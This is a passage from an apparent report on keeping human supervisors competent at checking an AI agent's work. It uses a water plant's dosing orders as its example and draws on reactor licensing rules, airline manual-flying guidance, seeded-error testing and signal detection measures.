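Using the full procedure rarely should also help keep it from becoming routine. Otherwise a supervisor could write down each order's weak point as mechanically as Bainbridge's operators kept their logs. Identical entries from one storm to the next would be a warning sign, but seeded errors would be a better test.

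## How much of the work must deciders still do themselves?

A better approval screen helps only a supervisor who has the skill to use it. Writing down a suitable dose takes two minutes, but someone who hasn't run a jar test for three years has little to base the figure on. To preserve that skill, the plant has to give some of the preparation back to its deciders and work out how much is enough. Nuclear and airline regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because reactor operators and pilots may have to take over from a machine at short notice.

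### Reactor operators

American reactor operators who have worked too few shifts recently must work under supervision before they can resume normal duties. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator at a power plant to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant.

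Operators also requalify continuously, in programmes that last at most two years. They take a written examination in each programme and a practical operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 things to practise, 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years. These range from routine tasks, such as starting up and shutting down, to accidents an operator may never face, such as a loss of coolant. They also include a failed instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system, so operators rehearse what to do when their equipment is wrong. Operators can practise on a simulator if it behaves like their own plant and has similar controls. A plant may use its own programme instead of the standard list if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

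A water plant that copied these rules would have to be stricter about what counts as practice. The shift rule counts time in the role, no matter how much of the work automation does. Senior operators also get credit for directing a manoeuvre while someone else works the controls. Directing a colleague step by step is much closer to doing the work than approving a finished order is. If the water plant counted approvals as recent experience, a supervisor could qualify as current for ten years without testing the river.

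It is hard to say how well the rules work because every licensed operator must follow them, which leaves no comparison group. Regular training might explain why licensed crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study coped equally well with more and less automation, but the study had no crews without such training. Inspections concentrate on the programmes, which the NRC reviews at each plant every two years, with at least two examiners and about a week on site. A 2024 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General criticised unclear guidance on licensing examinations, which could lead to delays and to errors in requalification decisions. We can infer little from this about whether operators could handle an accident.

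### Advice to airlines

For everyday flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on persuasion. In 2013, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly entire flights. It says the captain should decide when, after considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. It also warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have a scientific basis.

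Training is compulsory, and the FAA has added six manoeuvres to it. One is flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, as the copilots of Air France 447 had to.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit done between the two alerts, found that the FAA couldn't tell whether its first alert had led to more hand flying. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to check this. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers admitted their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

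Simulator training didn't reliably fill the gap. None of the nine airlines' initial programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand, and only five of 19 training plans mentioned monitoring, the skill pilots use for most of a flight. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake. This is sensible for pilots, but the airline then learns only how well they fly with the autopilot on.

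The FAA agreed that pilots need manual skills and pointed to its new training rules, which airlines didn't yet have to follow. It rejected the auditors' proposal to base monitoring training on measurable standards and instead offered guidance on pilots' duties. Practice may have improved since then. After the 2017 alert, the FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* set out a plan to collect 324 responses from operators about what they had done, which suggests the agency still didn't know.

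Some evidence suggests that practice matters, but it doesn't show how much pilots need. The auditors cite a 2010 study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew on basic instruments alone. Their average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, where 4 met the FAA's standard. Yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have overestimated how much they practised, or practised with aids that the test took away. A paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, quotes a finding from *Flying the Needles* that first officers on the A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the A320. A340 pilots fly long-haul and so make fewer landings, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neither study compared an airline that required practice with one that didn't.

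### Ten minutes of watching the engines

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, handed a task back to people in an experiment and measured what happened next. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel themselves, while automation monitored the engines. They were also supposed to notice when the automation failed.

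All groups missed most of these failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, people took it over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The comparison groups kept using the automation. When the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures.

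Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill. People probably paid more attention afterwards, or had a fresher idea of what normal engine readings look like. The change of task may also have made them more alert, and the comparison groups had no similar change to rule this out. Since only about 40 minutes of monitoring remained, the experiment can't show whether preparing an order by hand on Monday makes a supervisor more careful on Thursday. Other research comparing how well pilots detect problems in manual and automated flight has had mixed results.

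The second group's arrangement is attractive because it uses practice time only for people whose monitoring has slipped. A water plant could do the same, but it would first need a way to identify those people.

### A hundred orders a year

Suppose the supervisor handles 20 dosing orders a week, 50 weeks a year. Preparing an order by hand, including the tests, takes an hour. Reviewing one that the agent has prepared takes ten minutes on average. Preparing every order by hand would take 1,000 hours a year, and reviewing every order would take about 167.

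If the supervisor prepares one order in ten by hand, that makes 100 a year. Each takes 50 minutes longer than a review, so the practice costs about 83 hours, a tenth of the time the agent would otherwise save. The plant can arrange the same 100 orders in several ways:

| Schedule | Gap between practice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders a week, drawn by lot | A few days | The supervisor tests the river regularly | Easy to skip in a busy week |
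| One day a fortnight without AI | Two weeks | The whole shift rehearses an outage | Every order that day is slower |
| One week in ten spent preparing orders | Nine weeks | The supervisor follows the river from day to day | Someone else must approve orders that week, and the gaps are long |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They tested neither with AI agents, so the evidence for all three schedules comes from other kinds of work. The closest experiment to rotation is Volz's flight-planning study, in which students who alternated between hand calculation and a tablet scored higher at the end than those who relied on the tablet. This is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance, and the students who alternated did half of the work by hand rather than a tenth.

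Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study seemed to do worse on days without AI. Occasional unassisted days may therefore not be enough to keep deciders competent if they treat those days as a nuisance.

Drawing orders by lot has an advantage over letting supervisors choose, because people will tend to choose the easy ones or none at all. Few of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied ever practised without automated help. The FAA's objection to quotas still applies, since no experiment supports the figure of one in ten. But the audit shows that having no minimum can leave nobody knowing how much practice people get. The plant could set a minimum, record it, and let the supervisor postpone an order on a dangerous day, as long as another replaces it that week.

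The agent should prepare these orders too, but hide its version until the supervisor has finished. Comparing the two gives the supervisor feedback, which Volz's students never had, and protects the public from an out-of-practice supervisor's mistakes. Where the versions differ, a further test can settle which is right. After a year the plant would also have 100 independent checks on the agent. But supervisors who know the agent is there may take less care, so a day without AI is a better rehearsal for an outage.

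### Faults that turn up every other year

Suppose that one order in 200 involves a dangerous fault in the records, such as an alkalinity figure from before a storm. A supervisor who prepares 100 orders a year by hand would then see such a fault about once every two years on average. If the faults occur at random, the supervisor has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of seeing none in two years, and about one supervisor in 12 would see none in five years.

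More live work is an inefficient way to solve this. The supervisor would have to prepare 800 of the 1,000 orders by hand to see the fault four times a year, which would take about 667 extra hours. Four simulated cases would take an afternoon or two. Physical skills also fade within months of disuse, so a fault that appears every other year gives too little practice to rely on.

The reactor rules suggest a better approach, which is to list the rare events that matter and rehearse each one on a fixed cycle. A water plant might choose 12, including an outdated reading, a delivery of the wrong chemical and a pump that delivers more than the screen shows. Four three-hour sessions a year, with three cases in each, would cover the list. Each supervisor would spend about 95 extra hours a year, 12 in simulation and 83 in live practice, and someone would also need time to write the cases.

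For work that is mainly documents, a simulator can be quite simple. A trainer takes an old case, changes one fact and asks the decider to prepare it from scratch. The reactor rules allow crews to rehearse some emergencies by standing at the real control panel and discussing what they would do. A supervisor could do the same beside the dosing pumps, but discussion would be poor preparation for a jar test, because much of the skill lies in doing the test and reading the result.

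Rehearsals can become too predictable. The Department of Transportation auditors describe a 2013 NASA study that presented pilots with abnormal events, sometimes in the scripted way airlines used for training and sometimes less predictably. The study found that what pilots learn from scripted events may not carry over well to real flights. A supervisor who knows that Tuesday's session is about old readings will know to check the dates. The sessions should mix faults with ordinary cases, change the details each time, and include some cases with no faults.

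Some simulated cases should also start from a finished order. Preparing work by hand gives deciders no practice at catching errors that only an AI makes. For example, a lawyer who personally researches every tenth brief would never come across a citation to an invented court case in that research. Deciders need to see examples of such errors, with explanations of how someone could have found them.

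### Newcomers prepare first

Preparing one order in ten by hand is too little for a newcomer, who has to build the skill that an experienced supervisor is maintaining. Anthropic's trial with software engineers suggests that learning a task with AI can leave gaps in understanding. In an apprenticeship, newcomers would prepare orders by hand before they could approve any.

Aviation offers a precedent. In a 2017 alert, the FAA told airlines to treat manual flight as the foundation for other technical flying skills. According to Department of Transportation auditors, Airbus planned its A350 training so that pilots would fly their first simulator session by hand, before using any automation. The auditors report no comparison with pilots who started with the automation on, so this is evidence only of what experienced trainers think works.

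At the water plant, an apprenticeship could have three stages:

1. For about three months, the newcomer prepares every order by hand, and an experienced supervisor checks the result.
2. The newcomer then prepares half of the orders and reviews the agent's version of the others, explaining each recommendation to the supervisor.
3. The newcomer may approve orders alone after showing that they can both prepare a sound order and find the fault in a bad one.

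In the first stage, the newcomer would prepare about 250 orders. That is a lot of ordinary practice, but there is a 29% chance that none of the orders would contain the one-in-200 fault, so newcomers also need simulated cases. The months are only a rough guess. Progress should depend on what the newcomer can do, because one person may need 100 orders and another 400.

The first stage alone takes about 208 hours longer than reviewing the agent's work would, not counting the supervisor's time. An employer may be reluctant to pay for this if trained people leave for a competitor that doesn't train anyone. Professional bodies or regulators could remove the competitor's advantage by requiring applicants for a licence to have prepared cases themselves. The training also has to happen before a plant's last experienced supervisor retires, because after that nobody is left to check the apprentices'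 work.

### Who waits, and who gets the worse result

Practice also burdens the people the work is meant to serve. A customer whose insurance claim is selected for staff to prepare by hand may wait longer, and gains nothing from keeping the claims staff competent. Choosing cases by lottery at least spreads the burden fairly. Urgent cases should be exempt, as should anyone whom a delay would cause lasting harm.

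Training without AI is riskier where AI gives better results. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found polyps in more patients while they had AI. If that difference came from the AI, a training day without it could leave some patients with a missed polyp. A hospital could reduce this risk by having doctors look for polyps in recorded videos instead, though they would get no practice in steering the camera. For live procedures, a second doctor could watch the AI's output and point out any missed polyps before the examination ends.

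This time is easier to justify if a lost skill would put many people at risk. Spending 95 hours a year per supervisor is modest when a town's water is at stake, but it would almost certainly be a waste for a team that approves hotel bookings, because a wrong booking is easy to correct and anyone can relearn the work in a day.

### Choosing what to let go

An organisation that tries to preserve every skill will give up much of what it gained from the agent, and its deciders will get too little practice at each one. The skills deciders need depend on their role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, finding its errors, and working with it to do better than either would alone. Taking over requires being able to do the whole job at a reasonable speed. Finding errors requires knowing what can go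 wrong and how to test for it, but not necessarily speed. Working with the AI requires a sense of when one's own judgement is better than the AI's.

A plant might therefore keep a few people on each shift who can dose by hand, and train all its approvers to find errors. The choice should also depend on which abilities fade fastest. An FAA document on manual flying cites Casner and colleagues' study as evidence that thinking skills erode quickly without practice. If the same is true of water treatment, the supervisor should spend less time practising with the pump controls and more time working out why a jar has stayed cloudy.

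| Skill at the water plant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alkalinity and running a jar test | Keep for all approvers | Gives them evidence the agent doesn't control |
| Recognising a reading that is out of date or implausible | Keep for all approvers, through simulation | Rare, dangerous and invisible in the agent's reasons |
| Estimating a dose roughly | Keep for all approvers | Exposes an absurd order in seconds |
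| Running the dosing for a whole shift without AI | Keep for a few people on each shift | The town needs water during an outage |
| Calculating the exact pump settings | Let go, but keep written instructions | Ordinary software can do it without the agent |
| Searching old storm records and laying out the change order | Let go | The agent does it better, and the work can wait |

The nuclear rules show that a regulator can adjust these demands to the design of the plant. One of the newer American rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, covers reactors designed to control accidents without relying on their operators. These operators still need initial and continuing training, but the owner bases its content on an analysis of the job. A water plant could similarly shorten its list if it installed an alkalinity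 sensor that automatically blocks unsafe doses, though someone would then have to know how to check the sensor.

Letting a skill go is reasonable if the work can wait or another reliable method can do it, and if a mistake would be noticed before it did serious harm. The plant should make that choice openly and record who will do the task if the agent is unavailable. The accountants who could no longer do their routine tasks had lost skills that nobody had decided to give up. If the plant relies on a contractor, it should also check that the contractor still has people who can do the work themselves, because the contractor may be using the same agent.

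## How can an organisation tell whether its deciders are still competent?

A water plant that gives each supervisor 95 hours of practice a year still needs to check whether the practice works. The figures it already collects are a poor guide to this, and some improve as a supervisor becomes less competent.

### Better figures, more bad orders

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 dosing orders, 50 of them faulty. A supervisor who catches 80% of the faulty orders and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones decides correctly on 895. A year later, in a similar batch, the same supervisor catches 60% of the faulty orders and wrongly rejects 3% of the sound ones. The approval rate has risen from 86.5% to about 94%, and accuracy has risen from 89.5% to about 95%, which is also the accuracy of someone who approves every order unread. A manager would see fewer delays and fewer mistakes, even though the supervisor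 has approved 20 faulty orders instead of 10.

Overall accuracy can hide the same problem in real data. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, it hardly changed even though people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Asking deciders how confident they are doesn't help either. *Looks Fine to Me* found that most of the programmers who let a defect through were confident in the result.

Speed is just as ambiguous. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves more time but leaves both errors in the brief.

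### Four tests that need no planted faults

The most direct test is to have supervisors decide past cases without the agent's help. A trainer takes an old case with a known outcome, hides the agent's order and asks the supervisor to set the dose from the raw readings. Orders that supervisors prepare by hand for practice can also serve as this test. Recording how far off each dose was, in milligrams per litre, is more informative than recording a pass or a fail. The plant should run the first round before the agent arrives, because later scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The test doesn't measure how carefully supervisors review the agent's orders, and one who sets good doses may still skim them.

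A quicker, two-minute test is based on the freeze-and-question method from simulator research. Just after an approval, a colleague covers the file and asks the supervisor what the river's alkalinity is, how much of it the new dose will use up, and what would go wrong first if the reading were false. Poor answers suggest that the supervisor approved the order without understanding it, but a supervisor who answers well might still have missed a fault.

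The third test is a blind second review, in which another person checks a sample of orders without knowing what the first decided. There are few enough rejections to check them all and see which were justified, but the test works badly for approvals if only one order in 200 contains a dangerous fault. If 100 approved orders all pass the second review, the plant can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are faulty. Lijo uses the rule of thumb that the number of clean checks needed is about three divided by the error rate, so it takes about 600 to show that fewer than one in 200 is faulty. Even that would not prove the first reviewer competent, because the agent might achieve that rate with nobody checking its work.

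Finally, the plant can compare review time with the complexity of the order. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, complex work that gets no more time than simple work, and people who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A supervisor who spends four minutes on both a routine adjustment and the order after a storm may have stopped reading closely.

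Shorter reviews can also be a sensible response to a better agent. Lijo models checking as a search for faults. In one example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and clearing up after one the reviewer misses takes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. When the error rate is well above that level, a tenfold drop justifies about 11.5 minutes less checking per draft. But a reviewer who wrongly believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value will cut checking by about the same amount. If more than about 8.5% of drafts are faulty, this reviewer appears to save 12 minutes per draft, but the organisation loses about 34 minutes per draft overall because it has to clear up the missed faults.

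Lijo tested this only on AI reviewers. A reviewer that had the drafter's true error rate let no wrong figures through. When Lijo gave it a rate one-tenth of the real one, it left seven more of the nine figures in each brief unchecked, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. People may react less strongly, but the result shows why a manager can't interpret review times without a separate estimate of the agent's error rate.

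### Fake guns in real bags

None of these tests measures the catch rate directly. If one order in 200 has a dangerous fault, a supervisor who handles 1,000 orders a year will see about five, and the plant may never learn of the ones the supervisor missed. To measure the catch rate, the plant has to insert faults of its own, known as seeded errors.

Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it added an image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item. If it didn't, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

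Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added the image of a fake prohibited item to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who did better on the fake images also did better on the real items. The study's model predicts that a screener one standard deviation above average on the images would find roughly 85% of the real items instead of 79%.

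The fake images therefore measure something real, but they are too easy. Screeners caught a larger share of them than of the items in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of the images won't necessarily catch 90% of actual weapons. Covert tests also cover hand searches, which the images can't. The equivalent at the water plant would be to give the supervisor a sample of known alkalinity and see whether they measure it correctly.

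### Why rare faults get through

Seeding errors also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the everyday work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

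The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work, but 12% of the same cancers in the session where half the cases were cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in everyday work, so these experts had missed tumours they could recognise. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the two settings also differed in other ways and each case had only one reader in the clinic.

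*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening research, describes part of the reason. In the studies it covers, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that a bag was safe when threats were rare. The effect on the supervisor could be much smaller or larger, because written orders differ from X-rays.

A water plant can copy the design of the mammogram study. If a supervisor misses a seeded error in live work, a trainer can include a similar error in an announced test a few months later. If the supervisor finds it in the test, they probably don't need chemistry training.

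### Unable to see the fault, or slow to object

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in everyday work (20% of healthy cases) than in the session (27%), though chance could explain the difference. People who miss more faults and raise fewer false alarms may be just as good at telling sound work from faulty work but need more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of that ability and of how much evidence a person needs.

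We can model each order as giving the supervisor some amount of doubt. The amounts for sound orders form one bell curve, and the amounts for faulty orders form another. Faulty orders cause more doubt on average, but the curves overlap. The supervisor rejects an order when the doubt passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means the supervisor objects less readily.

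d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For a catch rate of 80%, z is 0.84, and for a false rejection rate of 10%, it is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. For 60% and 3%, the values are 0.25 and −1.88, which again gives about 2.1, so the supervisor whose accuracy seemed to improve is no better or worse at telling good orders from bad ones.

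| Supervisor | Faults caught | Sound orders rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, slower to object | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Later, less able to tell | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The last two supervisors have the same catch rate but need different help. For the one who is more reluctant to object, the plant should first change the incentives or the workload. It could drop a form that only rejections require, remove a target for orders cleared per shift, or shorten the queue. Retraining makes more sense for the supervisor with lower sensitivity, but it may not be enough, because poor attention and motivation can impair detection as well as poor training, as Gaube and colleagues note in their own signal detection account of oversight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the method to AI overseers, also argues against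 relying on a single accuracy score, since the score can change either because an overseer has become better at telling good work from bad or because it has become more suspicious.

Rarity seems to affect mainly the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Sensitivity may have differed in the mammogram study, where the error rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in everyday work and 1.8 in the session.

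Reluctance to object isn't always a mistake. If 50 of 1,000 orders are faulty, the more cautious supervisor in the first row stops ten more faulty orders than the one in the second row, but also rejects about 67 more good ones. If only five are faulty, the same caution stops one more faulty order and rejects about 70 more good ones. Managers should decide how many good orders they are willing to delay to stop one faulty order before they ask anyone to object more often.

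If an organisation wants its deciders to object more often, a short session of checking work with many faults may help. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags, with frequent threats only in the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that such effects wear off over a few dozen images.

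Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by adding images with targets, which raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. They kept the workload the same by giving each image one initial reader instead of two. Their participants, who weren't radiologists, found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they didn't get convincingly better at telling images with targets from those without. Seeded errors can make people more willing to object, but this result gives little reason to expect that seeding restores a lost skill.

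The timing of feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A plant might therefore do better to discuss results once a month than to confirm each correct approval as it happens. However, the evidence on delayed feedback comes from a single publication.

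### Thirty seeded errors are too few

If the plant seeded errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, a supervisor with 1,000 orders a year would see about 30. If the supervisor caught 24, the measured catch rate would be 80%, but the true rate could easily be between 63% and 90%.

| Seeded errors caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
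| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Even a fall from 24 to 18 the following year could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 80% to 60%, the plant would need about 80 seeded errors in each year. That is one order in 12, or 16 seeded errors for every real one, so errors would no longer be rare in the supervisor's work.

Comparing supervisors is even harder. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the formula they used, 30 images would give a reliability of only about 0.4. If supervisors vary as much as screeners do, a ranking based on 30 seeded errors would reflect luck more than skill. The average screener saw 345 fake images in half a year, and few office jobs could include that many seeded errors.

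One solution is to pool the results. Ten supervisors with 30 seeded errors each would give the plant a fairly precise catch rate for the team, although less precise than the last row of the table suggests if the supervisors differ a lot. To measure individuals, the plant can add simulated orders. Reviewing 80 faulty and 80 sound ones, at ten minutes each, would take each supervisor about 27 hours. The plant doesn't need simulated orders to estimate how often a supervisor rejects sound work, because nearly all real orders are sound and a second reviewer can check the rejections. Airports often lack the equivalent figure for screeners because their systems count every bag a screener stops, including many that break other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

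An organisation learns more from each test if it asks deciders how much they doubt the work, rather than for a yes or no. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the teaching experts agreed less with a planted error than with a randomly chosen sound score 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The percentage doesn't depend on how readily each expert objects.

### What a failed test should lead to

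The plant should set the pass mark and the consequences before anyone takes the test. Otherwise a manager who is short of staff can decide afterwards that the faults were unfair.

If the pass mark is 21 out of 30, a supervisor whose true catch rate is 80% will still fail about 6% of the time, and one whose true rate is 60% will pass about 18% of the time. If all ten supervisors at a plant had a true rate of 80%, there would be a 47% chance that at least one failed. A supervisor's first failure should therefore lead to a second, longer test, with a colleague countersigning the supervisor's high-risk orders in the meantime. Buser and colleagues cite a recommended reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. At the airport they studied, reaching those two levels took an average of about 214 and 481 images, respectively.

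| Result | First response |
|---|---|
| Catches fewer faults and rejects fewer sound orders | Change the incentives, the queue or the staffing |
| Catches fewer faults and rejects as many sound orders as before | Rule out fatigue, then retrain on the kind of fault missed |
| Misses faults in live work but finds similar ones in an announced test | Shorten the queue, or hold brief sessions with frequent faults |
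| Finds faults but sets poor doses by hand | More practice, and no sole responsibility during an outage |
| Nearly everyone misses the same fault | Change the approval screen, or have software block that fault |

If the whole team falls below the mark, the plant should stop counting approval as a safeguard until the result improves. In the meantime, it could cap the size of dose changes or require a fresh laboratory reading for each one. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a break or a rotation after a supervisor misses seeded errors. This may be enough if the supervisor is only tired.

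### How the tests can do harm

The worst outcome would be a seeded error reaching the pumps. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test. The water plant could give each seeded order a hidden tag that makes the pump controller reject it, and test the block with the pumps disconnected. The false readings should exist only in the test copy, so that nobody later mistakes them for real data. If the plant can't guarantee all this, it should test only in simulation. It should never seed errors during a storm, when delaying the real order could do harm.

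A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake by assuming a real fault is a test and not reporting it. Everyone should treat a fault as real until the system reveals that it was a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats in fake images may wrongly take a message that no test was present to mean that the bag is safe.

Staff also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners considered about a third of the fake images unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of the fake images over the four years, but the data can't show whether they had improved or had become familiar with the images. The researchers recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches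 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative library and scores that allow for the difficulty of each image.

For written work, the best source of planted faults is probably the agent's own past mistakes, with the details changed each time. Experts should first check every fault and confirm that they agree on the right answer. Dong and colleagues had to discard eight of their 34 after a similar screening.

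Monitoring is also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers can use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Once a score affects someone's pay, they have a reason to raise it without improving their work. A supervisor judged on review time can leave a file open while doing something else, and one judged on catch rate alone can reject anything slightly unusual. Colleagues may also warn each other about the week's seeded errors.

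Telling staff that some orders are tests, without revealing which, makes the practice fairer and needn't spoil it. The airport's screeners knew about the fake images, and the radiologists had given written consent. The plant can also write down who may see individual scores, what they may use them for and when they must delete them. Usually only the supervisor and a trainer need the individual results, and managers can work with the pooled figures. But if a supervisor also fails the longer test, someone has to take them off high-risk orders, so the plant can't promise complete confidentiality and should say so before the first test.
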